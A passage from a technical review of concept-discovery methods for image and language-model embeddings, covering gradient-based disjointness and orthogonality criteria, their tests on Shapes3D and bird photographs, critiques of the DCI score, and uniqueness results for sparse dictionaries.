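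Leemann and colleagues illustrate a violation with a sky split into two components, "left sky" and "right sky", that always affect their pixels in the same way. The mathematics then also allows two blends of these components, the brightness of the whole sky and the contrast between its left and right halves. Requiring disjoint rows would exclude these blends, since each involves every pixel of the sky. Leemann and colleagues say that "lower sky" and "upper sky" would be equally possible, but strictly speaking, no combination of left and right brightness changes only the upper half.

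### The training loss and what it costs

Real encoders don't satisfy the conditions exactly, and a calculation from one or two images would carry over every irregularity in their gradients. Leemann and colleagues therefore search for the M that comes closest to satisfying the criterion over many images. For each image, they compute MJ_f, replace its entries by their absolute values and scale every row to length one. Calling the result N, the loss is

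L(M) = average over images of ‖NNᵀ − I‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each off-diagonal entry of NNᵀ measures how much two concepts overlap, from 0 if they are sensitive to entirely different pixels to 1 if their sensitivities have the same pattern. Scaling the rows prevents M from lowering the loss merely by shrinking.

In the first image of the example, the two embedding coordinates overlap by 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.4. The correct M reduces the loss to zero. The blends z₁ + 2z₂ and z₁ − 2z₂ overlap completely and have a loss of 2. We leave out the absolute values to search for perpendicular rows instead. The same blends then have a loss of zero in that image, as the theory predicts.

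The method needs the encoder's weights, or at least its gradients, but no labels or access to the generating process. Computing J_f usually takes one backward pass through the network per embedding coordinate. For 224 × 224 images with three colour channels and an embedding of 512 numbers, each Jacobian has about 77 million entries. The encoder doesn't change during the search, so we can compute the Jacobians once and reuse them at every step. In a timing test with 20,000 steps, the search took around 1,100 seconds for disjoint rows and 1,000 for perpendicular rows, while PCA and ICA each took about 320.

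### Two synthetic checks

Leemann and colleagues built two collections of images to test the theorems separately. FourBars consists of greyscale images in which three bars vary between black and white and a fourth moves vertically. Each component alters its own pixels, but the effects have the same size in every image, so the ratios of their magnitudes never vary. The theory predicts that the disjointness criterion will succeed on these images and the orthogonality criterion will fail. ColorBar shows one bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position. Its effects are perpendicular and their ratios vary, but they share pixels, so the theory predicts that the orthogonality criterion will succeed and the disjointness criterion will fail.

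For both collections, they calculated a faithful encoder from the known generating process and scrambled its output with a random matrix D. They scored the results with DCI, which equals 1 when each discovered concept predicts exactly one component. On FourBars only the disjointness criterion recovered the components, with a perfect score, and on ColorBar only the orthogonality criterion did. Gradient descent behaved like the direct calculations but converged more slowly on ColorBar.

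These checks confirm the algebra and show that ordinary visual changes, such as recolouring and moving an object, can meet the conditions. Because the encoders were built to be faithful, the checks don't show whether training produces such ones.

### Lighting, occlusion and shared pixels

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images don't strictly meet their requirements and that the results depend on how badly the images violate them. Lighting is a problem because it changes nearly every pixel. Suppose the pixel values are logarithms of light intensity, so that a brighter lamp adds z₁ to all four pixels and a paler object adds z₂ to the first two. J_g then has the columns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which are neither disjoint nor perpendicular.

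A faithful encoder with e = z has the gradients

J_f = [[0, 0, 1/2, 1/2], [1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2]]

The embedding measures the lamp from the background, and the object's surface from the difference between the object and the background. It is correct, but its rows overlap. Adding the first row to the second makes them disjoint and reduces the loss to zero in every image. The method therefore returns z₁ and z₁ + z₂, where the second concept is the object's apparent brightness, which blends its surface with the lighting. The zero loss does not indicate this error, because the brightness of the background and the apparent brightness of the object generate the same images as the true components and, unlike them, have disjoint mechanisms.

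Objects that can move in front of one another cause a different problem. The definition of disjoint mechanisms allows a component to control different pixels in different images, as the moving bar in FourBars does. But if two birds can fly anywhere in the picture and their positions combine freely, in some images the edges of both birds cross the same pixel, and its value depends on both positions. The mechanisms are disjoint in every image only if the birds never overlap, so some combinations of positions must be ruled out. The proof of Theorem 3.3 needs disjoint effects only in the image it uses, so it would still apply to pictures with well-separated birds. If one bird completely hides the other, however, the hidden bird's position has no effect on any pixel. The column of J_g for that position is zero, and no encoder can recover the position from that image.

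An object's size and colour affect some of the same pixels even when no objects overlap, because changing either one changes the pixels at the object's edge. DSReg, described earlier, can still separate components that share some but not all of their pixels, but it must start from an embedding that differs from the components only by a rotation.

### Encoders that respond to irrelevant changes

The second property of a faithful encoder is the hardest to justify, because it concerns pixel changes that never occur in the data. In the original four-pixel example, the first two pixels always change together, so suppose they have the same value in every image. If we add 0.25(x₁ − x₂) to the second embedding coordinate, no embedding in the data set changes, and e = Dz still holds exactly. PCA and ICA would return the same results as before, since they use only the embeddings. But the gradients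 are now

J_f = [[1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4], [1/4, −1/4, 1/4, 1/4]]

In the first image, the loss of the correct M rises from 0 to 0.8, while a matrix that returns z₁ and z₁ + 3z₂ has a loss of 0.09. The search would therefore return a blend instead of the correct M, even though the components are encoded perfectly.

Leemann and colleagues expect trained encoders to be nearly insensitive to such changes. They cite earlier work in which the gradients of trained networks highlighted the relevant parts of an image, though noisily. They suggest replacing plain gradients with smoothed ones, or with integrated gradients, a related measure of each pixel's contribution. The loss works with these measures too, but the theorems cover only plain gradients.

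A robustness study added random noise to the gradients of a modified FourBars, with effect sizes varied so that both criteria could succeed, and ran the search for 500 steps. Without noise, both criteria scored above 0.9 on DCI. The scores fell as the noise grew, but the disjointness criterion stayed slightly and consistently ahead. At a noise level of 0.1, the true gradients were already hard to see by eye.

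Random noise is a mild test because it has no pattern that favours any particular blend. Lighting shifts the best solution in the same direction in every image, so averaging over more images doesn't remove the error. The study did not vary the generating process, so it doesn't show how much occlusion, lighting or shared pixels would reduce the scores.

### Orthogonality without a linear encoding

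Both theorems rely on a linear encoding. Gresele and colleagues studied the harder case in which the mixing function may be nonlinear and there is no trained encoder to start from. They kept the assumption that the components are independent and added orthogonality as a second constraint. For a mixing function whose Jacobian has the columns J₁ to J_K, they measure violations with

log(|J₁| × |J₂| × … × |J_K|) − log|det J|

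This contrast is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] it is log √2, or about 0.35. The first term contains the same product of column lengths that explained why VAEs favour certain axes.

Gresele and colleagues prove that their contrast detects two families of false solutions. One is the percentile construction from the height and weight example, which has a positive contrast whenever the observed variables are dependent. The other contains the maps T that rotate components after making them Gaussian. For these, the proof also requires the true mixing function to be conformal, meaning that at each point the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular to each other and equally long.

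Other alternatives may remain after two families are ruled out, and Gresele and colleagues mention a case in which recovery fails. In a round Gaussian cloud of points in a plane, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, and so are the distance from the centre and the angle. Changing the two coordinates in either pair also moves a point in perpendicular directions, since moving it outwards is perpendicular to moving it around the centre. The method of Leemann and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because distance and angle are not linear functions of the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

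Later work proved full recovery for restricted kinds of functions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) cites *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) as proving this for conformal maps and independent components. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) still describes the orthogonality approach as lacking a comprehensive account of when components are identifiable.

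Simon and colleagues try to recover components that may be dependent. Instead of independence, they require that every combination of component values can occur, however rarely. Their example is the position of a ball on a field. If the field is rectangular, any horizontal coordinate can occur with any vertical one, but the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle. The condition therefore selects the horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a curved strip, such as one bend of a running track, it would select distance and angle instead.

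The proof compares two solutions that meet the conditions. Once each component is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the map between the solutions takes a K-dimensional cube to itself. This map must send faces to faces and edges to edges. Because the components' effects are also perpendicular, the only maps left along the edges are reorderings and sign changes. The result extends from one corner to the whole cube because the functions are analytic, meaning their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere.

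This last step also assumes that any rotation between the two solutions already shows up when we vary one component at a time. This assumption concerns pairs of possible solutions, so we can't check it by looking at one generating process. The argument also relies on the corners of the cube, where every component takes an extreme value at once. If height and weight are strongly correlated, the corner for people who are both very tall and very light contains almost no data. The theorem recovers each component only up to a nonlinear change of scale, which is weaker than Me = PSz.

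In simulations with three, six and nine components, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models with and without a penalty based on the contrast of Gresele and colleagues. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the components, while those with it often nearly recovered them. Dependent components were about as easy to recover as independent ones. Enforcing the constraint efficiently in high dimensions remains an open problem.

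Orthogonality also helps explain the occasional success of VAEs. According to Simon and colleagues, *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) proved that separate noise levels for each coordinate of the code push the Jacobian towards orthogonality, which is close to what Rolínek and colleagues had found. Simon and colleagues tested this by giving a β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution that allowed correlations between coordinates, without changing the training objective. Averaged over ten seeds, its DCI score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of three-dimensional shapes. The ordinary β-VAE's scores on the three-dimensional shapes had a wide spread of 0.30. The pressure towards independent codes was the same in both versions, so it can't account for the difference.

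Structure other than perpendicular effects can also make recovery possible. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies images that are sums of separate images, one for each object. Each object has its own block of components, such as its position and size. The paper gives conditions under which an additive decoder that reconstructs the images exactly also recovers the blocks, even when the components are dependent and many combinations never occur. The components within a block may remain mixed. The decoder can also produce images with new combinations of the objects it has seen.

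Additivity alone doesn't guarantee recovery of the true components. The same image can be written as a sum of contributions from the lamp and the object's surface, or from the background brightness and the object's apparent brightness, so the theorem needs further conditions. Opaque objects that hide one another don't fit the model, because where they overlap, a pixel shows only the object in front, not the sum of the two. The guarantee applies to a decoder trained for this purpose, so it doesn't by itself identify concept directions in an existing classifier.

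## How the methods perform on trained image encoders

In a 2023 study, Leemann and colleagues also ran PCA, ICA and their two gradient criteria on encoders they had trained. They analysed more than 300 embedding spaces and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. No later study appears to have repeated the four-way comparison, though newer work has tested some of the methods separately.

Most of the tests use Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated pictures of one object in a plain room. Six components determine each picture: floor colour, background colour, object colour, object shape, object size, and orientation.

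### The DCI score

Knowing the six components makes it possible to score a method. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three criteria that Eastwood and Williams formalised in 2018. As *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) defines them, disentanglement asks whether each concept captures at most one component, completeness whether a single concept captures each component, and informativeness how much the concepts reveal about the components. Leemann and colleagues report the disentanglement part, which takes four steps:

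1. For each component, train a predictor that estimates its value from all the concept values, and record how important each concept was to the prediction.
2. For each concept, rescale its importances so that they add up to one. Call them P₁ to P_K.
3. Give the concept the score 1 + P₁ log P₁ + … + P_K log P_K, with logarithms to base K.
4. Average the scores, giving more weight to concepts with more total importance.

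With six components, the formula gives these scores:

| Importance of the concept for the six components | Score |
|---|---|
| All for one component | 1 |
| 0.75 for one, 0.25 for another | 0.69 |
| 0.5 for each of two | 0.61 |
| 0.75 for one, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.46 |
| Equal for all six | 0 |

An average of 0.61 can therefore mean that every concept is an equal blend of two components. Small differences in the average can also matter. It is still 0.87 when four of six equally weighted concepts are perfect and the other two are equal blends of the same two components.

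Leemann and colleagues say that a score of 1 is usually out of reach because networks encode some components nonlinearly. Curvature alone does no harm, since a concept value equal to the cube of an object's size still predicts only size. The trouble comes when the encoding mixes components nonlinearly. Suppose the embedding is

e = (z₁ + z₂², z₂)

Any linear combination that contains z₁ also contains z₂², so no matrix M can isolate z₁. In one of the models, none of the methods could separate shape from size, probably for this reason.

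### Training on correlated data

In the full Shapes3D collection, the components are independent. To correlate two of them, Leemann and colleagues scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and drew each image with a probability proportional to

exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/(2s²))

When s is small, few images have very different values of z₁ and z₂. If both components take many evenly spaced values, their correlation is about 0.16 at s = 0.7, about 0.4 at s = 0.4, and nearly 0.8 at s = 0.2. The other components stay independent.

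The formula comes from *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), in which Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out how VAEs handle correlated components. They prove that a model with independent codes can't be disentangled if it exactly reproduces the distribution of data with correlated components. If each code depended on just one component, the codes would be dependent too, which contradicts the assumption that they are independent. When the components are independent, a disentangled model can fit the data perfectly, but so can many other models.

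The trained models accordingly mixed correlated components in their codes. Träuble and colleagues correlated object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D and measured how hard it was to separate the codes for the two. This entanglement score rose as the correlation strengthened, from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13 at s = 0.7, 0.26 at s = 0.4 and 0.38 at s = 0.2, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much weaker on two other datasets. On dSprites, for example, the score rose only from 0.11 to 0.17.

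In a typical strongly correlated case, one code followed the direction in which size and angle rise together, and a second code captured the departures from it. But the encoder still distinguished the two components. When Träuble and colleagues showed one model combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small angle, it reconstructed them, and their codes extended the grid formed by the codes of the training images. A linear regression on 100 labelled images then cut the entanglement score at s = 0.2 from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one component worked even better, often giving a perfect DCI score. These embeddings therefore contain information about the components that a linear method could recover, if it can find the right directions without labels.

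### Correlated components in Shapes3D

Leemann and colleagues trained four kinds of VAE with s = 0.4 on each of three correlated pairs, for twelve cases in all. They fitted the discovery methods on the correlated images but computed the scores on the full, uncorrelated collection. On the correlated images, a concept that tracked only floor colour would also help to predict background colour, and the score would penalise it. The table shows four of the twelve cases. "Unit axes" means the encoder's own coordinates serve as the concepts.

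| Concept directions | β-VAE, floor and background colour | β-TCVAE, orientation and size | DIP-VAE, floor and background colour | FactorVAE, orientation and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit axes | 0.497 | 0.659 | 0.631 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.263 | 0.450 | 0.158 | 0.556 |
| ICA | 0.574 | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.340 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.617 | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.595 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.556 |

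The disjointness criterion scored highest in eleven of the twelve cases. On average it beat the unit axes by only about 0.05, partly because the score covers all six components and only two, floor and background colour, were correlated. On those components alone, the better of the two mechanism criteria scored 0.16 to 0.29 higher than the unit axes, depending on the encoder.

PCA never improved on the unit axes, and it did worst on DIP-VAE. This fits the theory, because DIP-VAE's penalty pushes the codes to be uncorrelated with equal variances, and PCA cannot determine a rotation for such codes. ICA improved on the unit axes in only two of the twelve cases. Without correlation, it scored higher than the axes for three of the four encoders, though for DIP-VAE the difference was negligible (0.870 against 0.868).

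The unit axes beat every method in only one of the twelve cases, FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size. This shows that post-hoc discovery can make a good set of concepts worse. As in the earlier lighting example, a blend can have a lower loss than the true components when images violate the mechanism conditions, and Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that Shapes3D meets these conditions only roughly.

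Leemann and colleagues claim in their abstract an improvement of "up to 29 %". That figure comes from the first column of the table and compares the disjointness criterion with the unit axes. The improvement over ICA is 12 per cent. The unit-axis baseline was also unusually low. The β-VAE's unit axes scored 0.497 at s = 0.4, but 0.650 without correlation and 0.666 with the stronger correlation of s = 0.2, where they slightly outscored the disjointness criterion (0.645). Correlation alone can't explain a dip at the intermediate level, so part of the 29 per cent may be due to a weak batch of models.

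The methods did worse on MPI3D-real, which contains photographs of a robot arm. No score exceeded 0.39, and for β-TCVAE the unit axes scored higher than all four methods with every correlated pair. The VAEs reconstructed the arm only as a blur, so their embeddings may not have contained enough information about it.

### Gaussian components

Leemann and colleagues next removed the non-Gaussianity that ICA requires by resampling Shapes3D so that all six components were approximately Gaussian. They then increased the correlation between floor and background colour step by step.

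The β-VAE handled weak correlations, but the scores of both its own axes and ICA fell once the correlation passed 0.5. The two mechanism criteria averaged 0.145 higher than the axes up to a correlation of 0.85. Above 0.85, their scores fell to the level of the axes, possibly because the encoder had merged the two colours. If so, the encoding no longer has full rank, and no unmixing matrix can separate the colours.

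In a second version, they correlated more and more pairs of components, at about 0.7 where the covariance matrix allowed it, until every component was correlated with another. The mechanism criteria kept a steady lead over the β-VAE's axes, as the theorems predict. This is the clearest evidence in the study for using the gradients, because PCA and ICA did no better than the unit axes.

### A classifier's embedding

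VAEs learn to reconstruct images, whereas post-hoc explanations usually concern classifiers. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained a small network to sort Shapes3D images into eight classes, defined by combinations of four binary properties: object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. They also mislabelled some images near the class boundaries. The embedding had six dimensions, and each method had to extract four concepts from it.

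| Concept directions | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit axes | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

When the components were uncorrelated, ICA scored far higher than the other methods. Training a classifier gathers the embeddings into clusters, which makes their distribution strongly non-Gaussian. The components were also nearly independent, so the conditions of Comon's theorem roughly held. At s = 0.2, ICA's score had halved and the disjointness criterion scored higher.

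The order reversed because ICA got worse. The disjointness criterion's score rose only from 0.369 to 0.392, less than the standard error of the first figure. A method that ignores the components' distribution should be this stable. But the theorem guarantees full recovery whether or not the components are correlated, so a score below 0.4 without any correlation means that at least one of its assumptions failed. One candidate is the requirement that each component affect separate pixels, since an object's colour and shape affect overlapping pixels. Another is the assumption of a faithful encoder, since training a classifier doesn't require it to ignore irrelevant pixel changes completely.

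ICA's score rose again at s = 0.1. Leemann and colleagues suggest that two components this strongly correlated act as one, which makes the problem easier because only three nearly independent components remain.

The unit axes are a weak baseline here because the comparison used only the first four of the six coordinates, and nothing makes those four more informative than the other two. It's also unclear which components were correlated, because the main text lists floor and background colour while the appendix lists object and floor colour. Floor colour, which is in both lists, isn't among the four properties that define the classes.

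### Photographs of birds

The largest encoder in the study was a ResNet50 that Leemann and colleagues trained to recognise 200 bird species in the CUB-200-2011 photographs. It had a 512-dimensional embedding and classified about 77 per cent of the test images correctly. They searched the embedding for 30 concepts. The first concept that the disjointness criterion returned ranged from white birds to black birds, and the second was similarly easy to interpret.

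Nobody knows the true components of a photograph, so there is no DCI score for this test, but CUB provides 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Leemann and colleagues split each concept into its positive and negative halves, averaged the values over each species, and looked for the attribute with the highest rank correlation.

The average correlation over all 30 concepts was 0.559 for disjoint mechanisms, 0.545 for ConceptSHAP, 0.535 for independent mechanisms, 0.527 for ACE, 0.440 for PCA and 0.390 for ICA. The difference between disjoint mechanisms and ConceptSHAP, which has no guarantee of recovery, is about as large as the variation between runs (0.011). For the single best concept, PCA had the highest correlation at 0.789, compared with 0.701 for disjoint mechanisms.

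These correlations are much weaker evidence than a DCI score:

- Choosing the best of 312 attributes inflates the result. Even if the attributes were unrelated to one another and to the concept, the best correlation across 200 species would be about 0.2 by chance. Leemann and colleagues report that PCA and ICA were not much better than random directions.
- A blend can correlate well with an attribute. If white wings and white heads usually occur together, a concept that mixes them will match either one.
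- Several concepts may match the same attribute, so a method gets no penalty for finding whiteness ten times.
- Averaging over species hides anything that varies within a species, such as lighting or pose.

The theorems don't cover this case either, because they require as many directions as the embedding has dimensions. ICA was also at a disadvantage because CUB contains fewer than 12,000 images, a small sample for a search in 512 dimensions.

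### Problems with the DCI score

The comparison on Shapes3D is only as reliable as DCI, the score it uses. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) points out that DCI can give a low score to a concept that captures one component well and all the others equally poorly. In the table of examples above, a concept with 0.75 of its importance on one component and the rest spread evenly scores 0.46, less than an equal blend of two components. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) constructs a case in which DCI and two other scores fall when they should rise.

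The score also depends on the predictor. According to *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), it is highly sensitive to settings such as the depth of the decision trees, especially with more dimensions. Leemann and colleagues used a standard library's default settings throughout, so their methods can be compared with one another, but a 0.64 from their study may not mean the same as a 0.64 from another. However, the review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) rated DCI the best all-round score when it uses random forests, despite the computing time and data it needs.

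Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic critique of the metrics in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They built artificial codes with a known relation to the components, so that any wrong score had to come from the metric. DCI fell close to zero for codes that mixed the components linearly, even though one matrix multiplication would have recovered the components. Low scores for unit axes are therefore weak evidence of how much information an embedding holds. When the number of codes grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of components, the score of linearly mixed codes rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although they were as entangled as before.

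Switching to another score doesn't solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues also tested the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each component with its most correlated code, and found that pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples. They conclude that no single metric is trustworthy in every setting. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) proposes new measures for dependent components.

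In the study by Leemann and colleagues, which method does best sometimes depends on the score used. For the β-VAE with correlated floor and background colour, the disjointness criterion raised the mutual information gap (MIG), which rewards components that one code predicts much better than any other, from 0.309 to 0.594. But its FactorVAE score was slightly lower than that of the unit axes (0.813 against 0.834). Locatello and colleagues had found that DCI and MIG tend to rank models alike, so agreement between the two here is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

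### Later tests of single methods

All the comparisons above come from the researchers who proposed the two mechanism criteria, and those with known components use small, mostly synthetic scenes. Independent tests would be valuable, but the later studies cover only parts of the question.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, applied ICA to the codes of a plain autoencoder, which learns only to reconstruct its input. They prove that if the decoder hardly distorts distances, separately trained autoencoders learn the same codes up to a rotation, a shift and a small error. ICA can then remove the rotation. The result extends to the true components under a similar assumption about the process that generates the data. They report state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. In a large model of microscope images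 of cells, ICA also separated biological differences from those caused by processing the cells in different batches.

This is a much better result for ICA than the one on correlated Shapes3D. The two results are compatible because the usual benchmarks have independent components. The encoders also differ, and a plain autoencoder may keep more of the non-Gaussian structure that ICA uses because it lacks a VAE's Gaussian penalty.

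Changing the training may be more effective than unmixing the embedding afterwards. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining parts of different images' codes gives valid new images. On Shapes3D, its DCI score was 0.84 when no factors were correlated and about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs were. Leemann and colleagues' highest score in their twelve cases was 0.748, though the two studies may have computed DCI differently. Because the method requires training a new model, it can't be used to explain an already trained encoder.

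*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is the nearest test on a large modern encoder. It checked whether unsupervised methods could rediscover labelled object classes, such as people and toilets, in the embeddings of the vision model DINOv3. Sparse autoencoders did better than PCA and k-means clustering, although all of them reconstructed the embeddings about equally well. PCA's direction for people often missed parts of the body, and PCA found no direction for toilets. The comparison didn't include ICA or the gradient criteria, and the classes that people chose to label need not be the components that generated the photographs.

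## Recovery from sparsity when concepts outnumber dimensions

The guarantees so far apply to a square matrix M, which yields as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. A network may encode more concepts than that. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) puts the embedding dimension of leading language models at roughly one to four thousand, and such a model presumably deals with many more topics, names and grammatical patterns. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model encodes them in overlapping directions.

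Suppose the number of components, K, is greater than the number of dimensions, d. The equation e = Dz can still hold, but D is wider than it is tall, and no matrix M satisfies Me = PSz for every z. Because e has only d entries, the outputs of M span at most d dimensions, while PSz spans all K. A nonlinear function of e can't recover the components without further assumptions about z either. The K columns of D are linearly dependent, so some non-zero vector n satisfies Dn = 0, and z and z + n produce the same embedding.

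The smallest example has three directions in the plane:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (1, 1)/√2

Suppose the concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2) stand for "red", "round" and "tomato". The embedding (1, 1) could come from z = (1, 1, 0), something red and round, or from z = (0, 0, √2), a tomato.

Sparsity makes the problem solvable again. A component is active in an input if its value is not zero. Often only a few are active at once, since a sentence about tomatoes rarely also concerns tax law. If this holds for every input, we can discard any explanation that needs many active components. Sparsity also rules out blends, as independence did for ICA. For example, if only one of two components is active at a time, their values might be z = (3, 0) in one input and z = (0, 2) in another. Replacing the components by their sum and difference gives (3, 3) and (2, −2), so both are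 now active in each input. The active components may still be correlated, and their non-zero values may be Gaussian.

### The spark of a dictionary

The columns of D form a dictionary. Each column is an atom, and the weights that combine the atoms into an embedding are that embedding's code. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews when a sparse code is unique. Uniqueness depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2s, no embedding has two different codes with at most s nonzero weights each.

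To prove this, suppose z and z′ are two such codes for the same embedding, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2s non-zero entries. Unless z = z′, this is a linear dependence between at most 2s atoms, which contradicts the assumption about the spark. The condition is also necessary. If 2s or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, we can move half of the terms to the other side of the equation and obtain two such codes for the same embedding.

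In the plane, no two of the three atoms are parallel, but a₁ + a₂ − √2a₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. With one active atom, 2s = 2 and the code is unique. With two, 2s = 4 and uniqueness fails. The embedding (2, 1), for example, has three codes with two active atoms:

- (2, 1, 0)
- (1, 0, √2)
- (0, −1, 2√2)

Ruling out negative weights removes only the last of them.

Any d + 1 atoms in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random atoms almost surely reach this maximum. In 768 dimensions their spark is 769, and codes with up to 384 active atoms are unique no matter how many atoms the dictionary has.

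The spark of a particular dictionary is hard to compute because it requires a search through subsets of atoms. A faster check uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms. Suppose p atoms of length one are dependent, c₁a₁ + … + c_pa_p = 0, and c₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product with a₁ gives |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁|, so p, and therefore the spark, is at least 1 + 1/μ. This bound can be very loose. Among 16,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.2. The bound then guarantees a spark of at least 6, and so unique codes for up to two active atoms, although codes are in fact unique for up to 384.

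A large spark also gives little protection against noise. It excludes exact dependence between atoms, but if a few atoms are nearly dependent, a small disturbance of the embedding can make a different code fit better. The theory of compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, asks for more dimensions in return for accurate recovery. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the requirement as

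d ≥ C s log(K/s)

where C is a constant. For 100,000 components with 20 active at a time, s log(K/s) is only about 170. A few hundred or a few thousand dimensions could therefore hold a very large number of sparse concepts.

Finding the sparsest code by trying every set of atoms takes far too long, even when that code is unique. A standard substitute minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the number of active ones. Bruckstein and colleagues review proofs that both criteria give the same code when the atoms are incoherent and the code is sparse enough. Outside those conditions, the substitute still returns a code, but it may be the wrong one. The three codes for (2, 1) have sums of 3, 2.41 and 3.83, so the substitute returns the second, even if the input contained a₁ and a₂.

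### A unique code does not make the dictionary unique

All of this assumes we know D. In concept discovery we know only the embeddings, and a different dictionary might describe them just as sparsely.

In the planar example, the embeddings lie on three lines through the origin if only one atom is active at a time, and each line identifies its atom. With two active atoms, the embeddings fill the plane, and any two non-parallel atoms can represent all of them.

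Even with a large spark, recovery also requires atoms to occur in different combinations. Suppose five atoms in four dimensions have spark 5 and two are active at a time, so that every code is unique. If a₁ and a₂ always occur together, the embeddings containing them fill a plane, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane could replace the two atoms. To identify a₁, the data must also include it with another atom, such as a₃. Then a₁ can be recovered from the line where the plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₁ and a₃. The planes share only the line along a₁, because any other shared point would have two codes.

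Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, turned this idea into a theorem. As Hillar and Sommer describe it, D must have a spark above 2s and the data must meet four conditions:

- Each code has exactly s active atoms.
- Every possible set of s atoms is active in at least s + 1 embeddings.
- Any s + 1 codes with the same active set span s dimensions.
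- Any s + 1 codes that don't all share an active set span s + 1 dimensions.

The dictionary is then unique up to the order and scale of its atoms, but only among dictionaries that satisfy the same conditions. A user who has trained a sparse model can't be sure that the learned dictionary satisfies them.

Hillar and Sommer removed the restrictions on the rival. In their theorem it may be any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every embedding with at most s active atoms. The proof follows the planes in the example:

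1. Consider the embeddings that share one active set. They fill the s-dimensional subspace that those atoms span.
2. The rival describes each of them with one of its own active sets. With enough embeddings, at least s of them must share an active set in the rival too.
3. These s embeddings span the whole subspace. The rival's s atoms can't span more than s dimensions, so they span the same subspace.
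4. Intersecting the subspaces of two active sets that share s − 1 atoms leaves the subspace of the shared atoms. Repeating this gives smaller and smaller subspaces, down to single lines. Each line contains one true atom and one rival atom, so the two dictionaries differ only in order and scale.

In step 2, s embeddings are enough for each possible active set of the rival. This gives s × T² embeddings in total, where T is the number of possible active sets. The theorem holds for suitably chosen codes and every dictionary with spark above 2s. For a given dictionary, (s + 1) × T embeddings are enough with probability one if every active set receives s + 1 codes with random weights. Both totals grow quickly.

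| Atoms | Active at a time | Possible active sets | Random weights, given dictionary | Fixed codes, every dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 135 | 4,050 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 646,800 | 78 billion |
| 10,000 | 20 | about 4 × 10⁶¹ | about 8 × 10⁶² | about 3 × 10¹²⁴ |

No collection of text or images could meet the requirement in the last row. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and much less data was enough in computer experiments that Hillar and Sommer report.

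Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data need not contain every active set. A smaller collection is enough if every atom appears in the same number of active sets and, for each atom, no other atom is in all the sets that contain it. For example, if the atoms are arranged in a circle and each active set is a run of consecutive atoms, K active sets suffice for K atoms. With 100 atoms and three active at a time, that means 100 active sets instead of 161,700, though each must occur in more than 323,000 embeddings. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to the noise.

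The result also drops two further assumptions that would be hard to defend in practice. First, it doesn't require the spark to be large enough to make every sparse code unique. Let a₁ to a₅ be perpendicular and a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅, with two neighbours on the circle active at a time. Then a₆ − a₁ equals a₃ + a₅, so codes with two active atoms are not unique in general. But a₃ and a₅ are not neighbours, so they are never active together, and the dictionary is still recoverable.

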